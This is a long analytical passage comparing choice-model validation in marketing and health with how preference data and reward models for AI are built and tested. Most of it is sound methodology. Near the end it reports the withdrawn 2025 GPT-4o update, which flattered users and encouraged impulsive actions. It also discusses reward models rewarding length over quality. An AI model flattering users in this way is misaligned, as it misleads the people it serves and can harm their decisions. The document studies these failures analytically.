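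The experiment is also evidence for ordinary holdout tests. The careful survey did better both on its own questions and in the market, so a researcher who had looked only at the survey hit rates, or only at a measure based on predicted probabilities, would have picked the right method. Holdout validity ranked the two surveys correctly, although it was a poor guide to how well either would predict the market. However, the market was an imitation, and the careful survey was designed to resemble real shopping, so part of its advantage may come from that resemblance.

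### What a single multiplier can hide

The usual correction multiplies all of a model's utilities by a single number. A multiplier below 1 doesn't prove that people are less consistent in the new setting, because some of the model's relative values may be wrong for that setting.

Suppose a reward model's scores for the two options differ by 2 in every pair, and people in the survey choose the option it favours 88 per cent of the time. In one imagined market, people value the same things but choose less consistently. In another, they choose as consistently as in the survey, but the model favours the wrong option in a fifth of the pairs.

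| | Less consistent people | Wrong values for a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose the option the model favours | 73% | 73% |
| Best-fitting multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share who repeat their choice when asked again | 61% | 79% |

The adjusted model would have the same hit rate and log-loss in both markets, but it would have recovered people's preferences only in the first. Having the same people choose repeatedly in the new setting shows which case applies. Hauser and colleagues had only one market choice from each person, so it is hard to say how much of the drop they found was due to inconsistency.

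Reward models have the same problem. If a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons is overconfident about users' choices, a developer can shrink all its scores until its predicted probabilities are right on average, but it would still score the wrong response higher in the same pairs.

### Annotators over a long session

A conjoint respondent answers perhaps a dozen questions, whereas a paid annotator may judge thousands of pairs under written guidelines. The annotator therefore has far more time to adapt, but AI responses are also more varied than laptops in a conjoint table. Annotators can't always judge accuracy by looking at the same place on the screen. They can see length and layout at a glance, so these are the most likely basis for a shortcut.

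Recent studies of annotators deal mainly with fatigue, and the evidence is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was consistent for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where they had more long runs. The researchers call this "autopilot". Runs could also get longer if the later batches contained more texts of one kind, but that alone wouldn't explain the fall in agreement.

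Annotators' accuracy can change in different ways as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used data from people who had each labelled 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.9 per cent. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. This second person passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers picked these annotators because their accuracy changed so much, so the examples do not show how common such changes are.

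*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, provides a counterexample. Two annotators labelled examples, with "annoying" among the possible labels, and unknowingly saw 80 of them twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67. After the first fifth of the work, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat. The other's jumped between two batches labelled on different days but showed no trend within either batch. A change of day may therefore affect judgements of taste as much as a long session does.

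*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels of AI responses for changes in an annotator's state during the work. It suggests that these changes may systematically distort preference labels and that the distortion may carry over into reward models, but it does not treat either effect as established.

Fatigue and adaptation should affect a reward model's test results differently. A tired annotator who clicks at random repeats fewer of her choices, and the model's accuracy on her held-out pairs falls. If an annotator instead adapts by choosing the longer answer, her consistency and the model's accuracy both rise. A developer who removes inconsistent annotators will therefore exclude those who click at random but keep those who choose by length.

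Developers could look for adaptation by showing each annotator the pairs in a random order and training two reward models, one on early judgements and one on an equal number of late judgements. The random order avoids a problem in the laptop experiment, where everyone saw the same questions late. If the model trained on late judgements predicts held-out comparisons by practised annotators better but users' choices worse, the annotators have probably adapted to the task. Li and colleagues suggest that breaks, unrelated filler questions and changes of format might reduce adaptation, but they did not test these.

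### Preference annotation as a survey

Written guidelines are meant to change how annotators judge. If the guidelines put accuracy above tone, annotators who follow them will agree with each other more often and repeat more of their own choices, but their answers will reveal less about how much they personally care about tone. Those labels are fine if the developer wants a reward model that applies the guidelines, but they shouldn't be treated as evidence of what people in general prefer.

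Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of a question affects people's choices. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid, where it could collect coins, spend fuel or reach a goal. Some answered "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question shifted choices slightly but significantly towards the route that collected more reward along the way. A question about which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment shows that wording can matter but not how much.

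They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. Some participants overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. Their labels could be perfectly consistent and still be a poor guide to what they would choose for themselves.

Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and Serena Booth develop the comparison with surveys in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the paper for the view that modelling preferences is a form of survey design, because annotators' judgements are survey measurements rather than direct observations of stable preferences. On this view, the instructions, the order of the pairs and the wording of the question are part of the measurement, and changing them may change the preferences that the same people express.

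Ghafouri and colleagues take a similar position. They point out that RLHF assumes that annotators have a preference about each pair, that the task captures it, and that the answers are combined sensibly. Survey research gives reason to doubt the first assumption. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that they had no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than answering a question about policy, and they expect the most trouble with judgements of harm, neutrality or emotional support.

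They recommend building checks into preference datasets:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat items in another session | The annotator had no real preference |
| Present equivalent items in different words | The annotator formed a preference on the spot |
| Randomise the order of presentation | The annotator was making as little effort as possible |
| Compare annotators on several items for each criterion | Annotators understood a word such as "helpful" differently |

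An annotator who always chooses the longer answer could pass all of these checks, especially if other annotators do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that a genuine preference should predict people's actual choices. She would fail that test if users don't care much about length.

### Score differences and strength of preference

If a reward model scores one response 2 points above another, it predicts that 88 per cent of annotators will prefer the first. Its predictions are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so the favoured response should win 88 per cent of the pairs given a probability of 88 per cent. Even perfect calibration doesn't justify reading the 2 points as a measure of how strongly people prefer the first response.

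Suppose annotators have learned to pick the longer of two equally accurate answers, and do so 95 per cent of the time. A calibrated reward model will score the longer answer ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, points higher. If only 60 per cent of users would choose the longer answer, the difference that fits their choices is 0.41. The model's difference is about seven times too large for users, but the model would still pass a calibration test on held-out annotator pairs. Even the 0.41 doesn't show how strongly any user feels, because everyone might be nearly indifferent, or 60 per cent might strongly prefer the longer answer and 40 per cent the shorter one.

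A developer could recalibrate the scores on a sample of users' choices. This wouldn't take much data, because the only number to estimate is the multiplier. If its true value is 0.5, then 400 independent choices between responses that the model scores 2 points apart would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.11.

The strength of a preference matters when an AI system has to weigh risks. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risky action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one with mediocre results. To choose between them, the system needs to know how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, but a single binary choice shows only which one a person prefers. Standard reward models have to infer the strength of the preference from many such choices taken together.

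Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of strength that is separate from accuracy. For many pairs of items, they correlate the size of the true difference in utility with the size of the difference the model predicts, ignoring which item is ahead. Doubling all the model's scores can ruin its calibration but leaves this correlation unchanged. A model that reversed every preference could still get a perfect correlation, so the measure is meant to supplement accuracy. It also requires the true utilities, which researchers have in simulations but not for human annotators.

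One training method uses clues about the strength of a preference, such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some annotators are always faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one person. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster choices. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as an ordinary reward model to reach the same accuracy.

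Those response times were simulated, and adaptation could make real ones misleading. An annotator who has learned a shortcut will probably answer faster late in a session, so the method would count her late judgements as stronger preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues allow response times to be grouped by labelling session as well as by person. Dealing with adaptation would require groups shorter than a session, so that the method compared each response time only with those just before and after it.

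## Do choices without consequences predict real ones?

Most conjoint respondents choose among products they will never receive or pay for. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what researchers infer from such choices and what they would infer if the choices had consequences. To reduce it, researchers use incentive alignment, which means designing a study so that participants may receive, and pay for, what they choose. Annotators who compare AI responses are in much the same position as ordinary survey respondents, since they usually judge answers to somebody else's question and then move on to the next pair.

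People tend to overstate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average bias at 21 per cent and found it larger for indirect methods, which infer a price from people's answers, than for direct questions about price. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, cite meta-analyses with estimates as high as a factor of 3.13. Some of these meta-analyses suggest that choice experiments are less prone to the bias than direct questions, which conflicts with Schmidt and Bijmolt's finding.

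### Paying for dinner

Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested incentive alignment in a Chinese restaurant, in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (2005). One group of 27 people chose among meals on paper, as in an ordinary conjoint survey. Another group of 27 answered the same kind of questions, but knew that the researchers would draw one question at random and that they would have to buy the meal they had picked in it, if any. Because any question might be drawn, they had a reason to treat each one as a real purchase. Everyone then made a real choice among 20 new meals or none, which a random guess would predict about 5 per cent of the time.

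| | Hypothetical survey | Incentive-aligned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the survey's own data | 41% | 32% |
| Hit rate on the real choice | 26% | 48% |

The survey with the better fit gave the worse forecast. But fit is measured on the data used to estimate the model, so this result doesn't show that the worse forecasting method would also have scored higher on held-out survey questions. In the smartwatch experiment, the method with the higher hit rate on held-out survey questions also predicted the mock market better.

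The pilot study suggests one cause. People chose "none" 25 per cent of the time on paper and 67 per cent of the time when the purchase was real, so the odds of refusing rose sixfold, from 1:3 to 2:1. In a logit model, this is equivalent to adding ln 6, or about 1.8, to the utility of refusing and leaving the meals' utilities unchanged. A model fitted to the paper choices could therefore rank every meal correctly and still predict more than twice as many sales as the restaurant would make.

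### Small samples and shared incentives

Hit rates of 26 and 48 per cent correspond to about 7 and 13 people out of 27. The difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points, so this experiment alone can't establish that the two rates really differ. Ding, Grewal and Liechty ran a second experiment with combinations of snacks, and the hit rates were much closer, at 13 per cent for the hypothetical survey and 18 per cent for the incentive-aligned one.

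Later studies had similar results. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, list 18 comparisons from earlier papers, including these two. The incentive-aligned survey had the higher hit rate in 17, although some of the comparisons share a control group and many are small. In the exception, which was about film streaming, both surveys had hit rates of about 90 per cent, which left little room for improvement. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, pooled 134 estimates from 34 articles with 12,980 participants and found that incentive alignment increases the hit rate by 12 per cent, a much smaller gain than the one in the restaurant. The pooled estimates showed larger gains for durable goods and services, and when participants had a better chance of receiving what they chose.

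A more serious objection is that the incentive-aligned survey shared its incentives with the test. Both asked people to choose a meal that they might have to buy that evening. If participants spend money more freely in an experiment than elsewhere, that habit would affect both the survey and the test, and the incentive-aligned model would score better for having learned it. Testing a reward model in the format used to train it raises a similar problem.

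The objection is easier to check when more time passes between the survey and the test. In 2009, Ding and colleagues gave people one test during the interview and another two weeks later.

| | Hypothetical, same day | Hypothetical, two weeks later | Incentive-aligned, same day | Incentive-aligned, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas cruise | 30% | 24% | 39% | 35% |
| Camcorder | 29% | 32% | 35% | 32% |

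The advantage lasted for cruises and disappeared for camcorders. With about 53 people in each group, neither result is precise.

The best evidence against the objection comes from a product launch. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a streaming service entered the market, then asked the same people five months after the launch whether they had adopted it. Incentive alignment still improved the predictions, even though participants were now spending their own money outside any experiment. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues give hit rates of 49 per cent for the hypothetical survey and 59 per cent for the incentive-aligned one.

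Wlömert and Eggers studied a service that was not yet on sale, using a procedure that Ding (2007) developed in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* for studies with only one real product to offer. A model uses a participant's survey answers to estimate the most she would pay for that product, and the researcher draws a price at random. She buys the product at that price if it is no higher than the estimate. Suppose the product is worth $100 to her. If her answers imply $130 and the drawn price is $120, she overpays by $20. If they imply $80 and the price is $90, she misses a purchase that would have gained her $10. She can avoid both mistakes by answering honestly.

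In the streaming study, the researchers announced this procedure but did not carry it out. Believing that their answers might have consequences was apparently enough to make participants answer differently.

Wlömert and Eggers also tested the dual-response question, which lets people refuse the option they have just picked. It improved predictions even without incentives. Combining it with incentives did not improve accuracy further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of what people would pay. Either method could have improved accuracy largely by better predicting who would refuse. If most people never subscribed, a survey that made refusal easier would have a higher hit rate even if it provided no new information about which plan people preferred.

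In an online experiment on food processors, incentive alignment improved predictions of people's own choices more consistently than predictions of strangers' choices. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues compared hypothetical and incentive-aligned surveys, each with just over 100 people. On three held-out choices made by the same people, incentive alignment raised the hit rate by 7, 8 and 15 percentage points, with the largest gain on the only task that allowed people to refuse. The researchers also used both surveys to predict how a separate group would divide among the options in five tasks. Incentive alignment reduced the average error in three tasks and increased it in two. These results don't contradict the higher hit rates, because errors about individuals can cancel out when their choices are combined into shares. But a company that wants only a sales forecast has less reason to pay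 for real products.

### Better questions without consequences

Besides adding consequences, researchers can make survey choices more informative by adapting the survey to each respondent. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also tested an adaptive survey, in which the respondent first designs her ideal product and then says which of several similar products she would consider. She chooses among those in knockout rounds until one is left. Unlike a standard survey, this one spends little time on options she would never buy.

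In their experiment on pizza menus, every participant received a voucher for a local restaurant, and the test was a choice among 16 menus. The standard survey with incentives predicted 22 per cent of the choices, the adaptive survey without incentives 33 per cent, and the adaptive survey with incentives 49 per cent. The first two did not differ significantly in the average probability they gave to the chosen menu. In the experiment with food processors, an adaptive survey without incentives also did about as well as, or better than, a standard survey with them.

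The researchers conclude that incentives make people think for longer but do not necessarily make their preferences more consistent. If so, a developer should not expect annotators to be more consistent when they have more at stake. Their choices might even be harder for a reward model to fit, as in the restaurant.

### Which option, and whether to take one

Haghani and colleagues reviewed comparisons of hypothetical choices with real or binding ones in four fields.

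| Field | Studies | Usual basis for comparison | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 18 | Purchases that participants might have to make | Significant bias in 11 |
| Environment | 15 | Mostly payments that participants might have to make | Mixed |
| Transport | 14 | Real trips, travel surveys and laboratory experiments | Significant bias in all but 2 |
| Health | 10 | Mostly decisions made in real life | Little or no bias in 7 |

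The differences between fields are hard to interpret because researchers measured different things. Consumer studies mostly looked at what people would pay, transport studies at how much travellers would give up to save time, and health studies often at whether patients accepted a treatment.

Many of the studies found bias in whether people said they would buy, but not in how they traded one feature against another. In an early experiment by Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder, people overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, people opted in three times as often when they didn't have to pay. Schramm and Lichters report that hypothetical versions of MaxDiff, a format in which people pick the best and worst of several items, also overestimated general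 demand.

The arithmetic of choice models helps to explain why trade-offs survive better. The extra amount someone would pay for a feature is

(utility of the feature) / (utility lost per dollar of price)

If people choose less consistently in a shop than in a survey, all their estimated utilities shrink by the same factor, and that factor cancels out of this ratio. Haghani and colleagues say the fields come closest to agreeing on the finding that hypothetical and real choices differ in scale. The ratio also stays the same if buying nothing becomes more or less appealing, because the utility of buying nothing is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

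But trade-offs can also change. Several transport studies found that drivers paid more to save time on real roads than their survey answers had implied. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, the value of time estimated from hypothetical choices was 70 per cent of the value estimated from otherwise identical real choices. Hypothetical bias can therefore make estimates of what people would pay too low as well as too high, so a developer can't remove it with a standard discount.

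In one food experiment in the review, information about taste had more effect when people had to buy and eat the product, while information about health risks had more effect when the choice was hypothetical. In another experiment, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers suggested that people enjoy appearing generous, which costs nothing in a survey. Annotators might likewise give more weight to caution and politeness in an answer than they would if they needed to use it, though none of these studies tested AI responses.

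### Predicting acceptance and refusal in health

Health researchers often test a choice model by checking whether it predicts who will accept a vaccine, a screening test or a treatment. They report sensitivity, the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted, and specificity, the share of actual refusals that it predicted.

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six studies with data on individuals, whose counts add up to 844 predictions.

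| | Accepted in reality | Refused in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted acceptance | 565 | 135 |
| Model predicted refusal | 73 | 71 |

The models correctly predicted 565 of the 638 acceptances, a sensitivity of 89 per cent, and 71 of the 206 refusals, a specificity of 34 per cent. Quaife and colleagues' estimates, which allow for differences between studies, are 88 and 34 per cent. Overall, the models were right in 636 of the 844 cases, or 75 per cent, while predicting acceptance every time would have been right in 638.

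The models can still help a clinic decide whom to telephone. When they predicted acceptance, 81 per cent of people accepted; when they predicted refusal, 51 per cent did, so a prediction of refusal is about as reliable as a coin toss.

Sensitivity was also high partly because the models predicted acceptance so often, for 83 per cent of people. If they had picked that 83 per cent at random, sensitivity would have been about 83 per cent and specificity about 17 per cent. Compared with random picks, the models gained more on specificity than on sensitivity, though specificity remained low. A fairer summary is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, which is zero for random predictions however often they predict acceptance. For Quaife and colleagues' estimates, it is 22.

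In nearly all the studies, most people accepted, which made models that tend to predict acceptance look better than they were. The exception was a study of health checks in pharmacies, where only 34 of 128 people had the check but the model predicted that 88 would. It was right 52 per cent of the time, while predicting refusal for everyone would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Models can also predict too many refusals. In a study of chlamydia screening, 19 people were screened although the model had predicted refusal, while only two were not screened although it had predicted acceptance.

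Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, updated the analysis with ten studies. Sensitivity was 89 per cent and specificity 52 per cent, which raised the combined measure from 22 to 41. The improvement is uncertain because the plausible range for specificity, 32 to 72 per cent, overlaps the earlier range of 23 to 46 per cent. Specificity was higher for surveys in clinical settings, and also for models that allowed for systematic differences in people's preferences and let the appeal of refusing vary at random. Refusal may therefore be hard to predict partly because a simple model gives everyone the same threshold for refusing.

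Two of the six studies in the 2018 analysis had records of real behaviour for only about a quarter of the people surveyed. If people who accepted were easier to trace, this selection would make the models look more accurate than they were. Zhang and colleagues also note that none of the studies they reviewed checked whether the trade-offs between attributes held in real life. The health evidence is therefore mainly about whether people accept what they are offered, which consumer studies suggest is the hardest part to predict.

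Adding an outside option to comparisons, so that annotators can reject both responses, lets a reward model learn about these rejections, but annotators who reject both still don't have to go without an answer.

### A forecast from real choices

Poor predictions could come from the hypothetical answers or from the choice model fitted to them. A test in San Francisco avoided hypothetical answers. Before the BART railway opened in the 1970s, McFadden's team collected data on how commuters actually travelled to work. They fitted logit models to these choices, then used the expected times and costs of BART journeys to forecast how the commuters would travel once the railway was available. After it opened, the team contacted them again. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, gives the results for 631 commuters in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009).

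| Way of travelling to work | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Car pool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry 15 per cent of commuters, but the actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden's team came much closer, although he said in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), that they had been lucky. The 6.2 per cent represents only 39 people in the sample and has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The team's forecast for driving alone was wrong by 4 points.

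The table also leaves out a large mistake that Train reports. The team had first treated walking to a BART station as a separate option and predicted that 12 times too many people would choose it. The models' estimates of how commuters felt about walking came from trips to bus stops, but walking was a different experience in the neighbourhoods around many BART stations. Real choices had given the team good estimates for most of the journey, but a wrong one for walking, a familiar feature, in a new place.

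Carson and colleagues regard tests like the BART forecast as the most rigorous kind. A logit model passed this one, but it was trained on choices that had consequences, so the result doesn't show that a hypothetical survey would have done as well.

### Annotators, voters and users

An annotator who picks one of two recipes doesn't have to cook it. Someone who asked for the recipe may cook it and find that the oven temperature was wrong. The difference matters most for qualities that people can see only when they use the response, such as whether a program runs or whether advice about a lease was correct. An annotator can judge nearly everything about a joke or a birthday poem just by reading it.

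Annotators do face consequences, but these may not encourage them to say what they prefer. An annotator who is paid per pair has a reason to hurry, and one who can lose work by disagreeing with a reviewer has a reason to predict the reviewer's choice. Incentive alignment means making the outcome depend on the option chosen, so higher pay alone is not enough.

Voting on Arena is closer to real use. Voters write their own prompts and can use the answers, but many may be testing the systems with questions whose answers they don't need. Voting for the wrong answer has no consequences for the voter unless she relies on that answer. Users of an ordinary assistant leave a record of what they do next, such as copying an answer, asking for another or returning the following day.

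| | Whose question it is | What depends on the choice | Main weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's comparison | Usually someone else's | Pay, and perhaps a reviewer's approval | The annotator doesn't have to use the answer |
| Arena vote | The voter's own, but possibly just a test | Little, unless the voter uses the answer | Voters judge at once, and are not typical users |
| Behaviour in use | The user's own | Whether the answer helps | Behaviour has many causes besides the answer's quality |

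A developer could use a version of the restaurant experiment to make annotators' situation more like that of users. Each annotator would bring several questions she needed answered, such as which train ticket to buy, and compare two responses to each. The developer would then pick one question at random, and the annotator would have to act on the response she had chosen. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did part of this by comparing answers to questions from their own past chats. Supplying the chosen option is easier than in a conjoint study because both responses already exist. But for many questions, a bad choice would have no consequences that an annotator would notice within a working day, and it would be wrong to make people act on medical advice to improve a dataset.

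Behaviour in use is also an imperfect standard. A user normally sees one response, so the record doesn't show what she would have done with another. She may copy an answer because she is in a hurry or can't tell that it is wrong. The responses that users see differ in many ways at once, as products in shops do.

Ratings also introduce selection bias, because most people don't leave them. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people are satisfied with a frank answer, and 850 of another 1,000 with a flattering one. If 5 per cent of satisfied people click thumbs-up and 10 per cent of dissatisfied people click thumbs-down, the frank answer gets 54 per cent positive ratings and the flattering one 74 per cent. The ratings differ by 20 points, although satisfaction differs by 15. Neither figure shows which answer people would, a month later, be glad to have received.

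### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the last of these problems in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

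The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this kind of signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the combination of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

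Before the launch, evaluations on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks. It gave more weight to the favourable results from users than to the testers' doubts and went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

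The update combined several changes, so the case isn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings. But the people in the trial were users asking their own questions, so annotators judging answers they didn't need can't explain the failure.

It also shows a limit of incentive alignment when the harm from a choice comes late. In the restaurant, participants received the meal and paid for it the same evening, so they could weigh the meal against its price. A user enjoys a flattering answer immediately, but the harm from a bad decision may come weeks later, and she may never connect it with the answer. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post about the same update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Haghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of consumer choices, where forecasts of market shares were very accurate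 at first but missed later changes.

Developers can rely on behaviour more safely if they track it for longer and choose outcomes that suit the task. For a coding assistant, they might record whether the code is still in the user's program a month later. For advice, they might have to ask the user whether it helped. Even then, some users would keep bad code because they hadn't noticed the fault, and people who followed bad advice may be reluctant to admit it.

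### When language models make the choices

A language model's held-out choices can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. They fitted a utility model to each language model's choices in each of four domains. On held-out pairs, the utility models correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices on average, and none scored below 88.9 per cent.

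The researchers then asked the language models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, they used one outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third, in separate prompts. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, the entry written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

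Entries written with an added instruction stressing the importance of a good performance won 76.8 per cent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Prompts that tied success to a harmful cause produced worse entries than prompts with no sponsor. The null result is therefore unlikely to mean that the judges couldn't detect differences or that the models ignored everything said about consequences.

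This test is demanding, however, because a person might prefer one charity to another and still write an equally good essay for either if she always does her best in a competition. Similarly, the utilities could accurately summarize what the language models choose without predicting how well they write. For a fairer comparison with the purchase studies, researchers could give each language model a task in which its actions determine which of two outcomes occurs, then check whether the fitted utilities predict the result.

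## Can the better predictor be the worse account of preferences?

Zhou and Ackerman's utility models predicted held-out choices well but did not predict how well the language models wrote. Sometimes the model that best predicts held-out choices describes their causes less accurately than a model that predicts worse. Marketing researchers encountered this problem in sales data, where the causes of a sale tend to occur together, as length and quality do in AI responses.

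### Prices that follow demand

Suppose an ice-cream seller charges more on hot days, when people will buy anyway. Her records show high sales at high prices, so an analyst who has the prices but not the temperatures may conclude that customers hardly mind paying more. Economists call this problem endogeneity. It arises when a variable in the model, here price, is correlated with something missing from the model that affects the outcome.

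The usual correction is instrumental variables estimation. The analyst finds an instrument, something that moves the price without otherwise affecting demand, perhaps the wholesale cost of cream, and estimates the effect of price using only the price variation that the instrument causes. With a good instrument, the estimate approaches the true effect as the analyst collects more data, while an ordinary regression stays biased.

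Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The Sense and Non-sense of Holdout Sample Validation*, show that the corrected estimate doesn't predict new sales better than the biased one if the held-out data come from the same process as the original data. The seller will still charge more on hot days, so a high price remains a sign of hot weather. The biased estimate uses this information, which the correction removes.

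The web appendix to *The Sense and Non-sense of Holdout Sample Validation* lists 26 marketing studies from 1990 to 2010 that corrected for endogeneity and also ran a holdout test. Several reported that the corrected model predicted better. The correction alone should have made predictions on an ordinary holdout worse, so the improvement probably came from other differences between the models.

### The same estimate on two kinds of holdout

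Suppose that firms advertise their better products more. Sales y depend on advertising x and on quality q, which the analyst can't observe:

y = x + q, where q = 0.5x + e

One extra unit of advertising causes sales to rise by 1. Let x have a variance of 1, and let e be unrelated to x with a variance of 0.75, so that q has a variance of 1. A regression of sales on advertising gives a slope of 1.5, because the slope also includes the effect of quality, which tends to rise with advertising. The table shows the average squared error of each slope on new data.

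| How firms set advertising in the held-out data | Slope of 1.5 (biased) | Slope of 1 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| More for better products, as before | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Without regard to quality | 1.25 | 1.00 |

If firms still advertise better products more in the held-out data, predictions from the biased slope are off by only e, while those from the true slope are off by all of q. The biased slope therefore predicts better by 0.25. If advertising is unrelated to quality in the held-out data, both sets of predictions are off by q, and the biased slope adds an error of 0.5x, so it predicts worse by 0.25. Ebbes and colleagues call held-out data of this second kind exogenous and recommend them to anyone whose main aim is a correct estimate.

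They also simulated yes-or-no choices with a very strong hidden correlation (0.93). On an ordinary holdout, the average squared error was 0.09 for the uncorrected model and 0.11 for the corrected one. On an exogenous holdout, the errors were 0.18 and 0.17, respectively. The order reversed as expected, but the corrected model's lead was so small that a researcher with a few hundred observations might have missed it.

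Exogenous data usually require an experiment. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (2013) discusses researchers who fit a behavioural model to one arm of a randomised trial and test it on the other. It points out that this is wasteful from a Bayesian perspective, which favours using all the data for estimation. If the hidden cause is constant within a group, the analyst can remove its influence without an experiment. For example, if each shop has its own fixed level of demand, the analyst can subtract the shop's average price and average sales from each week's figures.

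### Length as a clue to quality

Now let x be the length of an AI response and q its accuracy and thoroughness. Comparing two responses to the same prompt is like subtracting a shop's average, because anything about the prompt that raises both scores equally cancels out. But q doesn't cancel out, because it differs between the two responses.

A reward model receives the whole text, so quality isn't hidden from it the way the temperature is hidden from the analyst. But a network that can't tell whether a proof is valid or a reference exists may predict choices better by using length as a clue. Suppose users gain nothing from extra words themselves, but longer responses in the dataset tend to be more thorough. A reward model that gives some credit for length will then predict held-out pairs better than one that gives none, and a developer who compares the two on a random split will keep the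 one that credits length.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, then gave them four simple extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, results rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Some of the added inputs may reflect things people care about, such as safety, but we can't tell which ones do from the higher score.

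### Style and correctness varied separately

A test can make style uninformative by pairing every style with both correct and incorrect answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the better writer. Each answer comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists), which gives nine pairings per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairings, the same style as the incorrect one in the Normal pairings, and the less elaborate style in the Hard pairings.

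The best of nearly 40 reward models in 2024 did worse than a coin toss on the Hard pairings. Top scores have since risen sharply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93.5 per cent for a model of the same size, trained on a curated set of 40 million pairs. But the problem persists with ordinary data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemma family on a standard public preference dataset and found almost the same pattern as in 2024.

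| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Smallest Skywork-V2 model | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Best Skywork-V2 model | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma model, standard data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

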